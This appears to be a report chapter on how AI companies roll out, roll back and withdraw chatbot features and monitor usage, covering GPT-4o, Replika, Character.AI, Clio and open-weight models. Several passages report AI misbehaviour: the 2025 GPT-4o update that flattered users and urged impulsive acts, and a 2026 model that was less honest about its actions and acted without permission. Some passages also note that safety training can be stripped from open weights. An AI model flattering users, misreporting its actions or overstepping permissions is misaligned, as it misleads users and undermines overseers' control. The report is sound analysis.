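A romantic AI character is much easier to remove before millions of teenagers start using it. A company that is unsure about a feature can therefore use a *staged rollout*, giving the feature to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and raising that share while it looks for problems. If it finds one, it can do a *rollback*, which restores the previous version. *Withdrawal* removes a feature or model that people have been using, with no promise to bring it back.

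A staged release protects people only if the harm appears while few users have the feature and the company's measurements can detect it. A rollback restores the earlier software but doesn't undo harm that has already happened, so someone who quit a job on a chatbot's advice may still be unemployed. A company that withdraws a feature is assuming that users will be better off without it, including in the first weeks after they lose it.

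### From GPT-2 to staged rollouts today

Software companies had long sent updates to a few users first, but staged release became a topic of debate in AI when OpenAI used it for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and looked for misuse. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

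Each stage of OpenAI's GPT-2 release in 2019 was a bigger model that anyone could download. OpenAI could delay the next stage but couldn't withdraw a model it had already released. With GPT-3 in 2020, it began keeping its main models on its own servers and selling access. Companies that do this can release a single model to more people over time, starting with vetted testers, then a random sample of accounts, then everyone. They can also compare users who have the new model with similar users who don't, and reverse the release within a day or so.

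### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback was of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025), explain what went wrong. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback, including an added training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

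Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a random sample of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the test results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

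The rest took less than a week:

1. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday.
2. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage.
3. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability, even when other measurements looked good.

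A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The company was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery, so a test with ten times as many users would have produced the same misleading result more precisely. The rollout also took two days, which left little time for anyone to notice that a pleasant chatbot was giving them bad advice.

### The release that OpenAI scrapped

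In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on later models instead.

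*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had an obvious reason to look careful.

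In 2025 the doubts about GPT-4o came from testers' impressions, while in 2026 researchers had test results to support their doubts. The 2026 case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a launch because a few people felt uneasy. But by deciding before the launch, OpenAI avoided taking away a model that people had come to rely on.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company tests an update on some of its users to see whether it makes more of them suicidal. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which can serve as the starting rate. The company wants to detect a rise of a tenth, to 0.165%. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, that rise would mean 180,000 more people showing these signs each week.

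The company has to accept some risk of error. A common choice is 5% *significance*, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the update changes nothing, and 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve. The number of users needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

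Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. With 0.0015 and 0.00165, this gives:

7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001647) ÷ 0.00015² ≈ 1.10 million

The two groups together would contain less than 0.2% of the 1.2 billion users, so a company of that size can easily run the trial. A start-up would have too few users. With 100,000 in each group, it could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached about 0.203%, an increase of 35%. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many users, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates.

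With an imperfect detector, the trial needs even more users. If two-thirds of flagged users are false alarms, a measured starting rate of 0.150% means a true rate of only 0.05%. A 10% increase in real cases then raises the measured rate to just 0.155%, and each group needs about 9.6 million users to detect this.

#### Slow harms

If a feature harms people only after three months of use, a two-week trial will miss the harm, however many people take part. In the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, four weeks of friendly chats made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but a single session did not. People who react badly may also stop using the chatbot, which removes them from the company's data.

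A full launch also usually ends the comparison, because the control group gets the feature too. The company could instead keep a random 1% of users, called a *holdout group*, on the old version for a year. In a service with 1.2 billion users, that would be 12 million people, more than enough to reveal a gradual change. Those people would miss a year of any benefit, so a holdout suits a companion feature with uncertain effects better than a repair to the crisis classifier.

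#### Harms that spread

An A/B test works only if giving a feature to one user leaves the others unaffected. Suppose an update makes it easier to write cruel messages, and half the pupils in a school get it. They send the messages to everyone, so pupils in both groups become more miserable. The company measures only the difference between the groups, so the update may look harmless.

The standard remedy is to assign whole communities, such as schools or towns, to one version or the other. But people in the same town resemble each other, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 people from all over the country. The required sample grows by this factor:

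1 + (people per town − 1) × similarity

If the similarity between people in the same town is only 0.001, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), assigning whole towns of 10,000 users to each group multiplies the required sample by about 11. Each group would then need 12 million people, or about 1,200 towns. Comparing towns still can't capture harms that cross town borders, such as a general loss of trust in photographs. To detect those, the company would have to compare countries or points in time, which also differ in many other ways.

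### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

Some harms therefore become visible only after a feature has spread widely, when withdrawal is the main option left. The best-documented case of how withdrawal can affect users is Replika, a companion app. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic roleplay, a subscriber feature, from the app worldwide. Chatbots that had engaged in such roleplay the day before now responded to it with "let's change the subject".

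*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compares posts from before and after February 3, 2023, in Replika forums on Reddit. The sample is 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February of that year.

| Posts in the Replika forums | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
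| Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The balance of negative and positive posts did not worsen in this way at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the February change is the likely cause. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide hotlines.

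The mental health figures are the weakest part of the evidence because the researchers identified relevant posts using an imprecise list of words and phrases. When they read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, though 32 of these blamed changes to the user's Replika. Contented users also have less reason to post. The data show that the removal badly distressed some users, but not what share of users were affected this way.

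Surveys in the same paper help to explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users from the forums rated their relationship with the AI as closer than their relationship with a close friend, but less close than with a family member. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each from 0 to 100. Replika scored 64, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite game character at 55. The researchers acknowledge that these users were unusually devoted.

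In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companion. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold towards them or changed nothing. Some were also told that the company offered to restore the old version. Among people who imagined the cold update, the average mourning score was 51 without the offer and 39 with it. For the update that changed nothing, it was 8 without the offer and 16 with it. The offer therefore reduced distress about the cold update but didn't remove it, and it seemed to unsettle people who imagined no change.

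In a further experiment, participants reported some mourning even when they imagined that their companion had become better at understanding them. They scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. Participants who were told that their companion could now love more than 600 other users at the same time scored 40. All the participants were responding to a hypothetical update, so the scores are better evidence of which changes hurt most than of how much a real update would hurt.

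### The protests over GPT-4o

People also became attached to GPT-4o, although ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant and was not built for companionship as Replika was. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice.

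For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some of the users who depended on it had spent a lot of time learning to prompt it, and one wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to mention rights, and Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

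A much larger set comes from Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, which covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them according to rules that Wu had written. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% cited trust or an emotional bond
- 31% cited its style or the quality of its replies
- 29% cited users' rights
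- 28% said that nothing else could replace it

A post could count towards two reasons. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, so few of these people were using the hashtag to plan a move to another chatbot.

Both studies describe a small and very vocal group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People who switched to GPT-5 without objecting had no reason to use the hashtag. The number of posts is also a poor measure of distress. In Wu's data, posting was heaviest around the retirement in February, although OpenAI had given notice that time. This could be because notice gave people time to organise and because the second removal was permanent, so it doesn't show that notice makes the reaction worse.

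Attachment to GPT-4o was also one of the reasons to replace it. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If a model makes some people unhealthily dependent, they are likely to suffer most when the company withdraws it, but keeping it for their sake prolongs the dependence. Some protesters simply found GPT-4o useful, and a company can't distinguish them from dependent users by counting complaints.

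### Character.AI from restriction to bankruptcy

On November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. It had announced the change in late October and in the meantime limited these users to two hours a day, then less over the following weeks. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers' measures (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

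The change affected some of the app's keenest users. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, analysed discussions among 4,172 members of the company's official Discord server and found that half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. Most had created characters. Some used them to calm down, others to write stories or try out identities, so the restriction removed a creative hobby as well as a risk.

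Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The available accounts do not show that losing its teenage users caused the bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes it to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The restriction on teenage users may have reduced the company's income, but so may many other things, and the lawsuits over harm to minors began in 2024, before the restriction.

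Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that voluntary product controls can be fragile. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and the District of Columbia, warned the court that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The standard sale contract contained none of their nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

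By late November the coalition of attorneys general had grown to 42. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company planned to sell data from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also argued that any transfer of the platform must include the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws.

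*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder for the app as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, which offered over $32 million. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, so adults attached to a character won't suddenly lose it. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

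The published terms leave two gaps. First, if a fourteen-year-old registered as an adult, their account would be transferred unless Character.AI has detected the false age. Users who have since turned 18 may also have years of childhood chats transferred, and the attorneys general had objected to selling those too. Second, the announcement says the buyer will maintain Character.AI's safety standards but doesn't mention the rule against open-ended chat for minors. A court order could make the buyer keep that rule. Otherwise, the main constraints will be state law and the buyer's own judgement.

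### A duty to plan the ending

These cases suggest that a company should not launch a feature that it can't later remove humanely. Trials can't rule out slow or spreading harms, so the company may one day need to withdraw the feature. If many users are deeply attached by then, the company will hurt them whether it keeps the feature or removes it, and their attachment will give it an excuse to keep a profitable feature. It can easily avoid this dilemma before launch.

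A humane way to remove a character would include notice, a gradual reduction in use, a copy of the user's conversations and a way to reach human support. The character should not suddenly become cold towards the user. Companies could test how much notice to give by varying the period between groups of users and later asking them how they are.

The rule requires companies only to prepare users for a withdrawal, much as therapists prepare patients for the last session. One objection is that it implies companies should never launch a feature whose loss would upset people. But it would be unreasonable to require that nobody be upset, since people also grieve when a television series ends or a therapist retires, and nobody concludes that the series or the therapy should never have started.

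Attachment is also hard to foresee. OpenAI presented GPT-4o as a general assistant, not a companion. Blake and colleagues reply that the harms in such cases were foreseeable, and criticise companies that "launch and learn". A founder of Character.AI described its strategy as launching something general and letting people find the uses. I think the criticism is fair for companion apps and for any model released after Replika's users reacted as they did in 2023. For other features, a company could look for signs of attachment during the rollout and write a removal plan if any appear.

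The most serious objection to withdrawing a feature gradually is that the harm continues in the meantime. Suppose that a sudden withdrawal would cause 5,000 cases of serious distress and six weeks' notice would reduce this to 2,000. If the feature harms 200 people a week during those six weeks, giving notice leads to 3,200 cases in total and is the better choice. If it harms more than 500 a week, the company should remove it at once. These numbers are invented, and adding them together makes sense only if all the cases are equally grave, which they may not be. If a chatbot character is encouraging suicide, the company should block that content immediately and, if it can do so safely, leave the rest of the character unchanged.

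Finally, the rule could deprive people of something good. A lonely man might have ten happy years with a companion that no cautious company would launch. This is a reason to apply the rule mainly to features designed to create attachment, and to ask for a workable plan rather than proof that nobody will be hurt. The plan also needs funding. Character.AI warned that it would shut the app down if no suitable buyer appeared, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay for a gradual shutdown. A company that sells companionship could set aside enough money from the start to keep its servers running for the notice period.

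## Measuring use across the whole population

Before a company withdraws a feature or changes a default, it needs to know how people are using what it already offers. *Population-level monitoring* means measuring patterns across all or many users' conversations. Monitoring doesn't change the product by itself, but it can help a company choose which other control to use. If signs of attachment rise after the company turns memory on for everyone, it can reconsider that default. If they rise only among people who chat for hours every night, it can offer those people a limit they set in advance, without changing anything for other users.

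Moderating a single conversation means deciding whether this message breaks a rule or this person needs help, and then acting on the answer. Monitoring a population means finding out how many such conversations there are and whether the number is changing, so it can tolerate far more errors. Take the hypothetical crisis detector that caught 90% of users in danger, wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and was right about only one flag in eight. It flagged 1.1335% of users in total. Nobody should call the police on that basis, but a company that knows the detector's error rates can still work out how many users are in danger:

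true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

(1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the detector really flagged 1.05% of the other users by mistake, the true rate would be 0.094%, more than a third lower.

### Counting conversations that no employee reads

Companies could not hire enough people to read millions of private conversations, and most users would object if they tried. Anthropic's answer was Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works roughly like this:

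1. A language model goes through a random sample of conversations and answers a set question about each, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
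4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found misuse that could not be seen in any single conversation, including a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

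Grouping helps find problems that nobody thought to look for, but it is a poor way to count them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking the model for every user's attitude to running. The model might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a sedentary hobby. Similarly, a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will find something wrong in all of them. The appendix adds that the 94% figure applies to topics, and that the original tests did not cover judgements about users' feelings or the model's conduct. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

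Other companies have built similar systems. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, compare several of them.

| System | How it sorts conversations | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) | Groups free-text summaries | Minimum group sizes and a check by another model |
| OpenAI's usage studies | Applies classifiers with fixed labels | Removes personal details and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users |
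| Microsoft's study of health chats | Groups and names free-text summaries | Removes personal details first |
| Google's ATLAS | Summarises, then assigns categories | Removes personal details first |
| Urania, from Google researchers | Groups conversations and extracts keywords | A mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about one conversation |

### OpenAI's study of emotional use

The most detailed study a company has published on emotional chatbot use is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations. Broad classifiers looked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. When one flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked it for particular signs, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

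The team expected such signs to be most common among people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day it added the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode to its list and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. Its survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. Only a minority in each group did.

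The conversations showed much larger differences within the heavy group. Over three months, the team followed about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most signs appeared never or very rarely for the majority of these users, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most people's rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose.

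An average can hide a group like this. Suppose a service has 9,900 ordinary users, for whom 1% of conversations are emotional, and 100 heavy users, for whom 40% are. An update then raises the heavy users' figure to 60% (all the numbers are invented):

before: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

after: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.59%

The average across users has risen by 0.2 percentage points, the same amount as if ordinary users had gone from 1% to 1.2% and the heavy users hadn't changed. The company could probably ignore a small rise among ordinary users, but it should investigate a change that leaves 100 people having mostly emotional conversations with a chatbot. To tell the two apart, it has to report the heaviest users separately. A random sample of conversations won't help unless the company can tell which ones came from the same person.

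### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations that might weaken people's control over their own lives. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

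The team took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases, as a share of conversations | Conversations with signs that the effect occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
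| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 300 also showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

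The exact rates may be inaccurate. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation that the model rated "severe" counts toward that 95%. Even a small share of such mistakes could distort a rate as low as 0.076%. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

The differences between topics are more useful than the overall rate for choosing a control. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate could fall just because more programmers signed up. Some users had the AI script their romantic texts word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A company could start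 with relationship advice, for example by testing whether prompting users to talk to the other person reduces requests for ready-made messages.

Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. As with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, users seem to have approved of replies that may not have been good for them. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed too.

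### What usage data leave out

A classifier can only analyze the text of conversations. If someone sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it but never tells Claude, the data won't show the regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a minimum. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people who became more emotional were reacting to the chatbot or to something else, such as a bereavement.

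Usage data also lack a comparison group. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. But when the MIT and OpenAI trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs than text users. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice, and if voice were restricted, they might have the same conversation by typing.

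Many people use several services, and each company has data only on its own. If ChatGPT became stricter about romance and its romantic chats fell by half, OpenAI couldn't tell whether users had given up on AI romance or moved to Replika. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which tries to fill this gap by pooling 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models and agreed to share. The collection covers many services but is far too small to measure rare harms, and its conversations date from 2023 to 2025.

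Business traffic is often missing as well. The Clio paper and the disempowerment study both cover only consumer use of Claude. Business traffic includes office work, but also companion apps that start-ups build on a company's model. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, include developers' use of Gemini among their 15 million interactions, but Google's *Understanding the AI economy* acknowledges that ATLAS leaves out Workspace and the company's enterprise platforms. Chat data can also distort the picture of ordinary work. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a survey of workers in which the top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in chat data.

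Finally, the company decides what to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports on AI use don't mention erotic conversations, though the companies may have included them in a broader category. Much of what companies release concerns the topics of conversations. In OpenAI's latest figures, practical advice makes up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests and coding help 4.6%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Readers can learn almost nothing about harm from such figures. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its own product, but outsiders cannot know which studies a company has chosen not to publish.

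Virginia's legislature faced these gaps when it considered two bills on chatbots. Its technology commission, JCOTS, reported in August 2026 that there was little evidence that chatbots' design features cause emotional harm at the population level. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes this to small samples, short studies, products that keep changing, and the difficulty of separating a chatbot's effects from other influences in a person's life. It still recommends legislation to prevent the most extreme harms and to make companies release the information that researchers need. The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger, since it doesn't depend on already knowing which features cause harm.

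### Better evidence and what it would cost

One remedy is to let outside researchers design the studies. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, do this with its usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers received only grouped results and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Stanford's study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers 249,834 conversations. In early results that surprised the team, more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

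The pilot was slow and expensive, partly because Anthropic's staff reviewed every group before releasing it. They altered or withheld less than 5% of the groups in each study, mostly those that described how users got around safeguards. They also removed one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading groups. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and kept the final say over which data to share. The most important gap for measuring aggregate harm is that each study used a separate random sample of conversations, so none could follow a heavy user for months, whereas OpenAI's study could.

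Linking surveys to usage data, with consent, would reveal more about people's lives. In OpenAI's study, only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English to analyse. Anthropic tells interview participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. The largest project of this kind is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the Rutgers participants resemble ChatGPT users in general, that would mean about 110 of them, compared with an expected number of less than one in a group of 400.

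Volunteers may not be typical, however, because people who are ashamed of their conversations have a reason not to share them. Selecting people who have already been harmed, on the other hand, overrepresents harm. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use of chatbots. The study can show how their conversations went wrong, but not how often this happens.

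A company could do better by surveying a random sample of users every few months about their sleep, mood and friendships. Paying 20,000 people $100 each, the amount participants received in the MIT and OpenAI trial, would cost $2 million. If the company also gave a new feature to a random half of them, it could measure how the feature affected their lives as well as their chats.

The third option is a law requiring large services to publish the share of users who show certain signs, with separate figures for the heaviest users. Such a law could punish companies for looking carefully. If two services had the same share of troubled users, one whose detector caught 90% of them would report a rate three times as high as one whose detector caught 30%. An auditor could correct for this by running the same set of invented conversations through every company's detector and publishing the results.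 Regulators should also avoid fining companies whose rates go up, since more people may confide in a chatbot because it has become better at responding.

### The privacy objection

People who tell a chatbot about private matters have not agreed to have their conversations analyzed. Companies reply that no employee reads the conversations and that the results describe only groups. Annamalai and colleagues tested this claim on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. By planting specially written conversations, they got the system to reveal private medical details in up to 65% of cases, and the model meant to catch such leaks missed them.

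No one has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system, where the planted conversations would have to end up in a small random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Anthropic considers this impractical. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit didn't rule out their kind of attack, and that more people will have a motive to try it if more researchers get access.

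A stronger protection is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the results so that they reveal very little about whether any one conversation was in the data. In its basic form, it guarantees that for any possible result:

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, including a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* applies differential privacy to Clio-style summaries in a system called Urania. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania resisted their attack much better than Clio even at ε = 25, which gives a very weak formal guarantee. But Urania's summaries were less useful. Its guarantee also covers single conversations, so someone who has hundreds of them gets less protection.

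Simple counts lose much less. If each person can change a count by at most one, the standard method at ε = 1 shifts it by about one on average, so a company might report 1,501 distressed users instead of 1,500. For intimate subjects, companies should therefore publish counts in fixed categories and avoid written descriptions. This protects people from readers of the published results, but not from the company itself. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes one way to limit what insiders can see too, by processing encrypted data on secure hardware that releases only differentially private results.

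Even a perfectly secure count uses conversations that people thought were private. This seems acceptable when the company counts a conversation once, discards the label and lets users opt out, especially if it already runs safety classifiers on the same text. Tracking someone for months is much more intrusive, because the company must keep a record showing, for example, that this person has seemed lonely since March. A thief, a court or the company's own advertising team might want that record. Companies should create it only for people who have explicitly agreed, even though some of the heaviest users will refuse.

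## Open-weight models and users who move elsewhere

A company can monitor only the conversations that pass through its own servers. If it publishes an open-weight model, people can run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see what they do and loses most of its other product controls. Those controls also do little to protect people who leave a careful company's chatbot for a careless one's.

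### What a download leaves out

The downloaded files contain the model's trained behaviour but no accounts. Without accounts, the developer can't check anyone's age, cap their messages, ban them or show them a helpline. It can't recall the model either. OpenAI took about a day to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but if it had published that version's parameters, every copy could have gone on flattering people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the loss of these options as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

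Behaviour norms trained into a model survive a download better than product and deployment controls do, which is an advantage of training. But AISI warns that people who have the parameters can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Some of the product layer can return, depending on who runs the model.

| Control | A person at home | A small company's service | A large host |
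|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | None | Available | Can cut off a customer, but may not see that customer's users |
| Age checks | None | Available | Usually left to the customer |
| Rate limits | Only the computer's speed | Available | Available for each customer |
| Monitoring | None | Available, if anyone does it | Automated checks, if the contract allows them |
| Recall | Impossible | Can switch to another model | Can stop offering the model, though other hosts may continue |

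Running a good model at home takes a capable computer and some patience, which probably limits how many people do it. A small company can run the model for them. It could use every control in this report, but it may not have the staff. eSafety found that neither Chub AI nor Nomi checked all the models behind its service for unlawful material.

A large host runs models on its own machines for many customers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that each host's version of the same model is a separate service, with its own model variant, price, speed and reliability. They didn't test safeguards, but a host could add those too, and one filter would then cover every app it serves. However, an app developer who dislikes the filter can move to another host.

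### How much use has moved to open models

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion of the service's *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. About 52% of those tokens were roleplay, so open-weight roleplay made up roughly a sixth of all tokens on the service. Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year.

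These figures measure the amount of text rather than the number of users. A chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so a few people with very long chats can account for a huge number of tokens. The roleplay category also mixes adult content with games and storytelling, and an automatic classifier assigned it in a sample of about 0.25% of requests. OpenRouter's data excludes models that people run at home. There appears to be no public count of the companion apps or image generators that run on open-weight models.

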